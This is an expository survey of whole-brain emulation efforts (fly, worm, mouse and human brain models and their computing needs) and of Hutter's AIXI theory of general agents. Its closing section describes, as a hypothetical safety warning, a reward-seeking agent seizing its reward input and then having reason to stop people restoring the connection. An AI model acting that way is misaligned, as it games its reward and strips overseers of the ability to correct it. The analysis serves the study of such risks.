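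The number of missing values depends on the neuron model. Schons says that one detailed neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters. At that level of detail, a fly's 140,000 neurons would have seven billion parameters.

Some signals do not travel along the mapped wiring. Worms have more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift between cells that share no synapse. In a 2023 experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, partly because of neuropeptides. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model yet includes them.

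Synapses also change. Over milliseconds to seconds, a busy synapse can run short of transmitter and weaken, or release more of it and strengthen. The Tsodyks–Markram model reproduces this quite well with a pool of resources that each spike depletes and that then refills. The lasting changes that learning depends on are harder to model. A popular rule for them, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. In its simple form, the rule gives wrong results for bursts of spikes and for different firing rates.

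At best, a scan shows how strong each synapse was when the animal died, but not how that strength would have changed. To work out the rule for these changes, researchers have to follow living synapses, and the molecular reactions that alter them, for hours or days. Current methods cannot do this in enough detail.

### Why recordings do not fill the gap

An obvious remedy is to record a living animal's brain activity, scan the same brain afterwards, and adjust the missing values until the model's activity matches the recording. But nobody has recorded even 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution.

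| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of the total | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 150 | About half | 1.7 |
| Zebrafish larva | Over 70,000 | 70 to 80 per cent | About 1 |
| Fruit fly | About 1,500 | About 1 per cent | 8 to 12 |
| Mouse | Up to 1 million | 1 to 2 per cent | 6 to 10 |
| Human | Hundreds | Practically none | Enough to catch single spikes |

The animal recordings in the table come from calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a fluorescent protein that lights up when the cell is active. The method is too slow to separate individual spikes in many types of neuron. Implanted electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond but record from only a few hundred to a few thousand cells. Newer proteins that respond directly to voltage are fast enough, but so far work only for smaller groups of cells and short periods. Most of these methods require the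 animal's head to stay still, which rules out much of its normal behaviour.

Better microscopes might be enough to record activity across a fly's whole brain, because it is so small. A mouse's brain is too large for this, since tissue scatters light and blurs individual cells deeper than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Extrapolating from past progress, Schons estimates that robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not arrive until late this century, if ever.

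Even a complete recording could leave the values undetermined. If two neurons always fire together, for example, researchers cannot tell from a recording which of them is driving a third. Different sets of values can also produce the same activity under the recorded conditions but different activity under others. Researchers can resolve some of these ambiguities by switching neurons on or off and observing the effects. Testing every pair of neurons in a fly would be infeasible, but if neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on one another, researchers can use the wiring diagram to reduce the number of pairs to test by a factor of about 10,000.

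Another approach is to train an ordinary artificial neural network to predict the recordings, without modeling the biology. One group trained networks on data from 284 worms and could predict about 20 seconds of activity. Their error fell by a factor of about 1.57 each time the data doubled. If that trend held, accurately predicting two minutes of activity would require data from around 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, since its internal causes need not resemble the worm's.

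### Predicting function from anatomy

Since nobody can record a whole mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues hope that researchers can infer how neurons behave from their anatomy and molecules, an approach called structure-to-function prediction. Researchers would first collect, from the same small animals, both a wiring diagram with labelled molecules and recordings of how the neurons respond when stimulated. A statistical model would learn which physical features go with which electrical properties. Researchers could then apply the model to a mammal's brain that they had scanned but could not fully record.

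There is evidence that a scan can provide a usable estimate of one important missing value, the strength of each synapse. Researchers measured the strength of synapses electrically in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger.

In 2024, researchers built a model of the fly's visual system using wiring mapped by electron microscopy. They inferred from gene activity which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory. They left the remaining values, such as time constants and synaptic strengths, to be set by training, but made them identical for all neurons of the same type. They then trained the network of about 45,000 neurons to detect movement in film clips. The trained neurons reproduced properties measured in real flies, including the way certain cells respond to movement in one particular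 direction. When the researchers scrambled the wiring or the signs of the connections, the results became much worse.

This is the best evidence so far that anatomy can substitute for recordings, but the modellers had to know what the circuit was for. They could train the model on motion detection because decades of research had shown that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. Nobody could specify an equivalent task for most of the human cortex. The result therefore weakens the hope that a brain can be emulated without a theory of what its circuits do.

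It is also unclear how well a model learned from small animals would transfer to large ones. Many of the worm's neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes, and the worm relies on chemical signals outside synapses more than most animals do. Flies and zebrafish larvae have spiking neurons and are probably better animals to learn from, though neither has a mammalian cortex.

### Worms and flies in software

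| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Main shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm (from 2011) | About 300 | Worm connectome | Guessed cell properties; no feedback from the senses |
| BAAIWorm (2024) | 136 | Worm connectome, with fitted strengths | Under half the neurons; one behaviour |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly (2024) | 127,400 | Fly connectome | Identical point neurons; no learning; no body |
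| Eon Systems' fly (2026) | About 125,000 | Fly connectome | As above, but with a virtual body |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | Nearly 10 million | Inferred from databases | No connectome; cortex only |
| Fudan University's human brain (2024) | 86 billion | Inferred from MRI scans | No connectome; simple neurons |

None of these models meets the minimum standard for an emulation. Schons says every existing model would also fail an "embodied Turing test", in which an observer tries to tell a virtual animal's behaviour from a real one's, and that telling them apart is still trivial.

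OpenWorm, a volunteer project, set out to model the worm from its ion channels up to its moving body. Experimenters had measured only a small proportion of the worm's channels, so the modellers borrowed values from similar channels in other species. The model's neurons can make its body crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons receive no information about what the body encounters.

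BAAIWorm links a simulated worm's brain, body and surroundings in a loop. Chinese researchers modelled 136 neurons, each divided into many compartments, with 14 types of ion channel, and checked five representative cells against electrical recordings. They connected the network to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it, and it moves forward less well if the researchers remove its synapses or the branches of its neurons.

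BAAIWorm's developers tested the whole network by comparing how strongly each pair of neurons' activity was correlated in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. They had adjusted the synapses to reproduce such activity, so the comparison mostly measures how well the fitting worked. BAAIWorm's individual neurons come closer to the standard than those of any other model in the table, but the model as a whole still covers too little of the animal and has no neuropeptides.

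Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, took almost the opposite approach with the fly. He and his colleagues modelled nearly the entire brain but used very simple cells. Every neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same threshold, time constant and delay. They used software predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited others. Neurons were silent unless something stimulated them, and the model had no gap junctions.

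Shiu's team fitted only one value, the strength of each synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They chose it so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts reached about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then kept this value fixed and tested the model on other neurons, mainly in the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. They predicted which cells would respond to a taste or touch, which were necessary for a behaviour, and which could trigger it by themselves. Results from experiments on living flies matched 91 per cent of 164 predictions.

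This is an impressive result for a model with one fitted number, and it suggests that the wiring largely determines how these circuits respond. But the 91 per cent measures agreement about selected neurons in two well-studied circuits, not how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. Futurism gives the figure as 95 per cent and describes it as accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, which makes the model sound much closer to a working animal. Judging the score fairly also requires knowing how many of the predictions were that there would be no effect, since those may be easier to get right.

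The model includes about 91 per cent of the fly's brain neurons and uses a verified connectome, so it narrowly passes two of the tests for an emulation, but it fails those for neuron detail, plasticity, neuromodulation and a body. Mineault also points out that fly brains are very similar to one another. Their wiring largely determines what each circuit does, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does is learned. A method that relies on wiring alone could therefore work well in flies but poorly in people.

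In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu is a senior scientist and shareholder, connected his model to a virtual fly body called NeuroMechFly v2. In the company's video, the fly walks, rubs its front legs together and drinks from a bowl. A co-founder called the result the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. He said signals pass from the virtual senses through the full connectome to the body, and that the remaining problem for a mouse is scale.

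Those are the company's own claims, and no outsider has tested them. Eon used the 2024 map of a female brain, which does not include the nerve cord that turns the brain's commands into leg movements. Something other than copied wiring therefore has to convert those commands. As before, the brain model's neurons are all identical and its synapses are fixed. The fly is a good demonstration that such a model can drive a body, but it is not an emulation by the standard of the report that Shiu co-wrote.

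The newer map of a male fly does include the nerve cord, and by mid-September 2026 people were posting videos of its connectome playing video games such as *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly's creator acknowledged that it had been trained too heavily on one song and could not play others. The fly also made little use of what it saw.

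Other demonstrations added a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or used training to alter the connections themselves. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in these cases. A large enough trained program can learn to play from the activity of many different networks, so success at the game is not evidence that the fly's wiring helped. One way to test whether it did would be to shuffle the connections, retrain and see whether the score drops. Mineault is pleased by the public interest and thinks the nerve cord could greatly help modellers, but he considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

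### Models on the scale of a mouse or a person

Larger models cannot use a connectome, because none exists for any mammal. In 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. SciTechDaily reports that it had nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The neurons were modeled with realistic branches rather than as single points. The team built the model from the institute's databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions, so the individual connections are statistical guesses.

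SciTechDaily says that the model behaves like a real brain but describes no comparison with recordings from a living mouse. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model and co-wrote the 2025 report, called it a technical milestone, which is easier to defend. An earlier model from the Allen Institute shows why the comparison matters. In 2020 its researchers modelled a column of the mouse's visual cortex, with 52,000 detailed neurons, and adjusted it until its firing resembled recordings. A later study found that the model did not match a different electrical measure. To fix this, the modellers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

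The largest model comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, where Jianfeng Feng's team simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The team used MRI scans of Feng's own brain to guide the density of the neurons and the connections between regions. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours on 14,012 graphics chips, which is 120 times slower than real time.

The team converted the model's spikes into the signal that an MRI scanner would detect and found a moderate correlation with Feng's real scans. This is a weak test because each point in such a scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more, so many wrong models could pass it. An MRI scan also contains no information about single synapses, where Feng's memories presumably are. The run shows that a computer can handle a network with as many neurons as a human brain,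 but the model is still very far from a copy of any person's brain.

### Computing needs

The arithmetic for a mouse is surprisingly modest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron, with its synapses, needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For 70 million neurons, that gives

70 million × 0.3 to 4 million ≈ 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second

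70 million × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1 to 2 terabytes

A single advanced AI chip is fast enough for this, but its memory holds only about 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take four to eight chips.

For a human brain the estimates depend far more on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second. The more detailed scenario in the 2025 report has neurons with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and synapses that change over seconds but do not learn. In real time, it requires about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. That is some 160 million per neuron, or 40 times the top of the range for a mouse. The likeliest explanation is the cost of the synapses. A human brain has perhaps 170 trillion of them, and if a program spends eight operations on each one every 0.1 milliseconds, the total is

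1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>

In theory, some computers are already this powerful. The first version of xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 chips, had a theoretical peak of over 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. But chips reach their peak when they multiply large blocks of numbers, and a brain model's scattered connections would use them much less efficiently. A program that updated every synapse at every step might therefore need more operations a second than such a cluster could perform in practice.

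But most of those updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the human cortex usually fire only about 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, so a typical synapse receives no spike in nearly all of the 10,000 steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which can reduce the arithmetic by a factor of a hundred or more. The reduction is smaller if many neurons fire at once, because tracking the events also takes computation. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons still need constant updating.

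Event-driven programs skip the arithmetic for idle synapses, but the computer still has to store them, so memory becomes the limit before arithmetic does. If each of 170 trillion synapses has four changing values of four bytes each, those values take up 2.7 petabytes, or about a third of the fast memory in 100,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Communication between chips is a further limit. A neuron on one chip may have synapses with neurons on hundreds of others, which must all receive its spikes on time. To run in real time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the cluster must finish its calculations and exchange the results 10,000 times a second. Adding chips provides more computing power and memory but also increases the traffic between them. The Fudan model ran slowly because its chips spent so much time moving data.

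Hardware trends have made the imbalance worse. Peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Better software should help, since engineers have spent a decade learning to spread AI training across thousands of chips, and few neuroscientists have tried anything similar. The computing for a human emulation looks expensive but achievable if a five-compartment neuron is detailed enough, but these estimates are much too low if emulation requires modeling hundreds of compartments per neuron, or individual molecules.

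### A copy that cannot learn

None of these computing estimates includes long-term plasticity. As Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge, an emulation built to those specifications could not form new memories. It could not learn a new colleague's name or a new profession. It would still have everything the original person had learned, and it might reason well for as long as its ongoing neural activity kept the relevant information available, but short-term changes in its synapses would fade within seconds.

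A frozen copy of a brain could perhaps write notes and reread them, as people with severe amnesia do. Language models do something similar, since their weights normally stay fixed while they work and they keep track of a task through the text in their context. But a skill like playing the violin takes practice and cannot be learned just by reading about it. An AGI has to be able to learn the range of things that people can, so a frozen copy would not qualify, however intelligent it seemed in a brief conversation.

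Adding an approximate learning rule could make the emulation less accurate. The simplest rules, which strengthen a synapse whenever both its neurons are active, make synapses grow stronger without limit unless modellers add a constraint. A small error in a fixed synapse stays small, but an error in the learning rule alters the synapses repeatedly, so the copy could drift from the original or stop working. To detect slow drift, researchers would need to compare the copy with a living brain over months or years. In every species studied so far, the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life.

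## The case for AIXI as the definition of a general agent

Researchers pursuing whole-brain emulation have a working example of general intelligence but no exact rule for how it learns. Hutter started with an exact rule and left the search for practical approximations until later. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that Hutter intended AIXI as a gold standard for AGI with almost no adjustable parameters.

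The advantage of this order is that engineers know what they are trying to approximate. Genewein and colleagues add that people who forecast superintelligence by extending today's trends may be wrong about where the trends lead, whereas AIXI sets an upper limit. However fast computers become, no agent can learn from less data than AIXI does, averaged over all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, because understanding thermodynamics does not immediately enable anyone to build a combustion engine.

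### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff's method of prediction needs a universal computer, U, and a prior probability for every program. Imagine writing a program for U by tossing a coin for each bit. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a program that is ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as likely. The prior probability of a string of symbols x is the chance that a random program's output begins with x:

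M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, adding over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each program in the sum includes only the bits that U has read by the time it writes the last symbol of x, which avoids counting the same program twice. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the formula with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, because every program starts with some weight. They also connect it with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, because the shortest programs start with the most weight.

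Suppose the predictor has only three hypotheses. "Always 1" takes 3 bits to write, "fair coin" 4 bits and "alternate 1, 0" 5 bits, so their prior weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. After each symbol, the predictor updates the weights as in the coin example. The table gives each hypothesis's share of the total weight.

| Symbols so far | Always 1 | Fair coin | Alternate 1, 0 | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
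|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 101 | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/10 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The first 0 eliminates "always 1". The fair coin's weight halves with every symbol, so after four symbols it is 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256. The alternating rule's weight stays at 1/32, or 8/256, which is now 8/9 of the total weight. The next symbol is 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

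The real method includes infinitely many hypotheses, but the cost of not knowing the right one is still limited. Let ρ be any computable hypothesis, and let K(ρ) be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the key inequality:

M(x) ≥ 2<sup>−K(ρ)</sup> ρ(x)

Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about penalties:

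−log<sub>2</sub> M(x) ≤ −log<sub>2</sub> ρ(x) + K(ρ)

The left-hand side is the predictor's total penalty in bits, calculated the same way as the penalty used to train language models. It exceeds the penalty of any computable hypothesis by at most the number of bits needed to write that hypothesis down. In the example, the alternating rule predicts perfectly, so it has no penalty. The mixture gives 1010 a probability of 9/256, a penalty of about 4.8 bits, and its total penalty will never exceed 5 bits however long the pattern continues.

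If a program generates the sequence without any randomness, the number of mistakes is also limited. When the predictor always predicts the more likely of two symbols, each mistake eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest correct program, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

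The hypotheses include statistical models as well as neat rules. Troiani and Murfet prove that for a broad class of statistical models, a single program can reproduce the model's Bayesian predictions to within a constant factor. Solomonoff's predictor therefore does nearly as well as any such model on noisy data, with a fixed penalty for describing the model.

### Why favour short programs

A sceptic can ask why the world should suit short programs. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, a learner that beats chance in some possible worlds must do worse than chance in others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function that takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to guess where it takes 0. The three observations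 fit 19<sup>16</sup> functions, and exactly a nineteenth of these give each possible answer. Most people would guess 0, but the remainder when x<sup>3</sup> − 4x<sup>2</sup> − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits the observations, and it takes 0 to 9.

Simple guesses have worked before, but this does not prove that they will work again, because logic does not require the next problem to resemble earlier ones. Evolution could not have supplied the missing assumption from nothing either. If the first creatures had carried functions drawn evenly from all the possibilities, and only those whose functions gave the right answers for 4, 8 and 11 had survived, the survivors would do no better than chance on the next input.

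Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every learner needs some initial bias, and ask whether any better learner was available. Let q be all the information the learner can consult, such as the internet and its own code. They define a version of Solomonoff's predictor that favours programs which are short when they can look things up in q. They prove that this predictor's total penalty exceeds a rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in q. A rival whose code contains a stolen answer key to 100 yes-or-no questions could be about 100 bits ahead. But nobody can invent an answer key, because a short program cannot create information about data it has no access to.

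This is a good defence of Solomonoff's prior, though narrower than the word "universal" suggests. If someone picked the function at random, Solomonoff's predictor would do no better than chance, and neither would any rival without inside information. The theorem also assumes unlimited computation. For every predictor that a computer can run, there is another, about equally fast, that confidently predicts the opposite, and on some sequences the second outperforms the first by an unlimited margin. The sceptic is therefore still right about every learner that people can build. Critics including Tom Sterkenburg and Daniel Herrmann also reject Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for learning.

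### From prediction to action

An agent's actions affect what it sees, so its hypotheses have to say what would follow from each action. At step t, the agent takes an action a<sub>t</sub> and receives a percept e<sub>t</sub>, which consists of an observation and a reward r<sub>t</sub>. Each hypothesis is now a program that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts, and it cannot read an action before the agent has taken it. The mixture of all these programs is

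ξ(e<sub>1:m</sub> ‖ a<sub>1:m</sub>) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, adding over all programs p for which U(p, a<sub>1:m</sub>) begins with e<sub>1:m</sub>

Here m is the last step the agent cares about, and a<sub>1:m</sub> and e<sub>1:m</sub> are the lists of actions and percepts from step 1 to step m. The double bar separates the percepts, which get a probability, from the actions, which the agent chooses. AIXI's action at step t is

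a<sub>t</sub> = arg max<sub>a<sub>t</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>t</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>m</sub></sub> (r<sub>t</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) ξ(e<sub>1:m</sub> ‖ a<sub>1:m</sub>)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The mixture ξ weights one complete history, made up of the real past and an imagined future. The bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The last Σ adds the results over every possible final percept, and the max before it picks the best final action for that point in the history. The dots stand for the same pair of operations at each earlier step, back to the present. "Arg max" means the action that produces the highest total, not the total itself. Past experience affects the choice through ξ, because a program that would have produced different percepts in the past contributes nothing.

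Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one always pays 0.5. The right one pays either 1 every time, with probability 0.4, or nothing every time, with probability 0.6. With one press remaining, the left button is better, since it pays 0.5 and the right one only 0.4 on average. With two presses remaining, pressing left twice pays 1.0. If the agent presses right first, it will learn which kind of button it has and can switch if necessary:

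0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.1

The agent should therefore try the right-hand button. Hutter did not have to add a separate rule for curiosity, because an agent that plans ahead already values information that can improve its later choices. For the same reason, AIXI stops exploring when it expects to lose more reward by exploring than the information would add.

The mixture covers far more environments than most theories of reinforcement learning allow, including ones whose rules change and ones that contain other learners. Genewein and colleagues argue that it includes every environment that could physically exist if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, which Roger Penrose has questioned. The agent's designer also has to choose either a final step or a discount, which is a schedule that gives later rewards less weight. The theory does not determine which choice is right.

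### What the optimality results guarantee

A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history. Let V<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup> be the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> V<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup>

AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that it maximises this weighted sum, provided that the measure and the agent use the same universal computer. This does not guarantee the best result, or even a good one, in any particular environment. For example, no policy can do well both in a world where one first action makes all later rewards 1 and another makes them all 0, and in a world where the two actions have the opposite effects.

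A specialist can therefore beat AIXI at the task it specialises in. Genewein and colleagues say AIXI should eventually win as the range of tasks widens, provided it has the same training data. They also point out that AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure, not with a trained model.

Researchers have tried to prove stronger kinds of optimality. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reviewed these attempts and undermined several of them.

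| Property | Meaning | Does AIXI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Legg–Hutter score | Best average over environments, weighted by simplicity | Yes, if the measure uses AIXI's own universal computer |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does better somewhere and at least as well everywhere | Yes, but so does every policy |
| On-policy convergence | Its estimate of the reward from its own policy becomes accurate | Yes |
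| Weak asymptotic optimality | Its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero in every computable environment | No |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall itself shrinks to zero in every computable environment | No agent can have it |

Pareto optimality is somewhat informative for pure prediction. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter proves that no predictor can do better than the universal predictor on one source of data without doing worse on another. For agents the property is worthless, because every policy has it. Any policy and any proposed improvement on it must at some point choose different actions, and some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's choice and 0 forever after the other's. The proposed improvement does worse in that environment, so even a policy of doing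 nothing is Pareto optimal.

On-policy convergence guarantees only that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. It need not learn what would have happened if it had behaved differently, so it may never find a much better option.

A high Legg–Hutter score does not show that an agent can keep learning. Suppose the discount makes rewards after step k worth less than 1 per cent of the total. An agent that followed a table of AIXI's actions for every history up to that step would score within 0.01 of AIXI, whatever it did afterwards. The table is finite, so a computer could use it in principle, but it would be too large to store and nobody has a method for filling it in.

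### How far AIXI is from computable

Calculating the mixture exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce a given output and which run forever without doing so, and no program can decide this in every case. Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter worked out where AIXI ranks among them.

The most useful dividing line is limit computability. A quantity is limit-computable if an ordinary program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has done so. For example, a computer can determine whether a program halts in this sense by answering "no" while the program is running and changing the answer to "yes" if it stops. Solomonoff's M is limit-computable, but AIXI is not.

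Choosing the best action requires more than estimating probabilities. If two actions have almost the same value, which one is estimated to be higher may keep changing, and the computer may never settle on one. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin, ε, of the best. With ε set to 0.01, for example, the agent gives up at most a hundredth of the available range of rewards. At least one such policy is limit-computable, even for an agent with an infinite future.

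*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable, since ordinary computers cannot approach anything harder to compute. By that standard, the near-optimal version is a better ideal than AIXI. This answers the objection that engineers have nothing to approximate, but it does not address speed. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence, so any practical version has to take shortcuts.

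### What a bad prior can do

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. For prediction, the choice of computer matters little, because a program for one universal computer can run on another through an interpreter. If the interpreter takes seven bits, changing computers adds at most seven to the limit on mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee holds for agents.

In their main example, they choose any computable policy and call the resulting agent's prior dogmatic. The prior gives nearly all its weight to a hypothesis in which the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but all rewards are zero for ever once it deviates. The rest goes to the ordinary mixture. If the threshold ε is 0.01, the threatening hypothesis has a weight of

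1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the agent can then expect no more than about 0.0099 from deviating from the policy. It will obey the policy as long as the ordinary mixture predicts more than 0.01 from obeying.

For the agent with two buttons, the policy could be "always press left". Since that earns a reward of 0.5, the agent never presses right. Its experience cannot correct the mistake, because both hypotheses predict the same rewards for pressing left and their weights never change. On the computer that produces this prior, ordinary programs are only seven bits longer than on the original. Those seven bits lead a predictor to make at most seven more mistakes, but they can deprive an agent of nearly all the reward it could have earned.

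Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes every policy equally good for an agent with a finite life. The first part of each program scrambles the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. The prior gives every way of scrambling them equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to what it expects.

The same trick works on the intelligence measure. With a suitable universal computer, AIXI scores close to zero and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of computer.

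One response is that these computers are unnatural and a sensible designer would choose another. That seems right in practice, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily universal computers can simulate one another. His method would have given each computer a probability, but no consistent set of probabilities exists. Ebtekar and colleagues would instead give the learner all available information, including programs for any better computer. But their theorem covers prediction from data, and the dogmatic agent never collects the data it needs.

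Another remedy is to make the agent explore. BayesExp, an agent that adds a search for knowledge to AIXI, has an average shortfall from the best policy that shrinks to zero whichever universal computer is chosen. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a limit-computable version. But BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Its average shortfall can also shrink to zero because it has fallen into an inescapable trap, where even the best policy can earn very little reward. Some mistakes in real environments are irreversible, so more exploration is not always better. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

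### An agent outside its world

AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so none of them can contain an exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not think the game is running her mind. A real AGI would run on a computer inside the world it was trying to change, so its plans would have to allow for actions that might damage that computer or alter its program. But AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing the best action at every later step, whatever happens in the environment.

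The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as if both came from one program. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI. They test it in a simple environment where each percept copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns this copying rule. If they rescale its probabilities for the next symbol to add up to one, it learns any environment without randomness. They do not know whether this result extends to environments with randomness, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the action sequences that cause the failure, which they assume an adversary chooses.

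A more promising repair uses a reflective oracle to enlarge the set of hypotheses. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used such an oracle to construct a version of AIXI that belongs to its own set of possible environments. This version is also easier to approximate than the original, because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists.

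*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several agents. Each agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself. If the true universe is among them, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. Reflective oracles allow the set of hypotheses to be large enough to include universes in which agents predict one another.

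The change also affects how the agents behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are identical copies, an agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world defects. One of Meulemans and colleagues' agents treats its choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and so cooperates. This follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the choice itself counts as evidence. Causal decision theorists disagree, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

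These results largely answer the complaint that AIXI cannot model itself or its equals. But they still assume unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter say leaves it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to itself. One reason for a real machine to improve its program is that its computer is too slow, a problem an agent with unlimited computation never has.

### Where the reward comes from

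AIXI's formula includes the reward but not the purpose it was chosen to serve. This causes little trouble in chess, where the rules determine who has won. A general agent would need a person or a device to judge its work and send it a number. Suppose a supervisor types in a score after each task. Two hypotheses explain the past scores equally well: the reward depends on the quality of the work, or it depends on whatever number reaches the agent's input. Their predictions differ only if the agent can change the number without doing the work. It may be worthwhile for AIXI to test whether it can, just as it was to press the right-hand button.

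How tempting this is depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 a step, while taking over the input costs ten steps without reward and then earns 1 a step. Over m steps the two plans earn

0.9m and m − 10

Taking over the input is better whenever m is greater than 100. A more capable agent might do it faster, which would make it worthwhile over a shorter period. The agent would also have a reason to stop people from restoring the original connection.

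Defenders of AIXI can reply that this is a useful warning about powerful reward-seeking agents, not a flaw in the mathematics. Ebtekar and colleagues list the early discovery of safety risks among the reasons to study such models. That is a fair defence of AIXI as a theory, but it counts against using AIXI as a design. Some variants seek information instead of a supplied reward, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that these also have limit-computable approximations. These variants avoid the reward-channel problem but give people no way to tell the agent which tasks to do.

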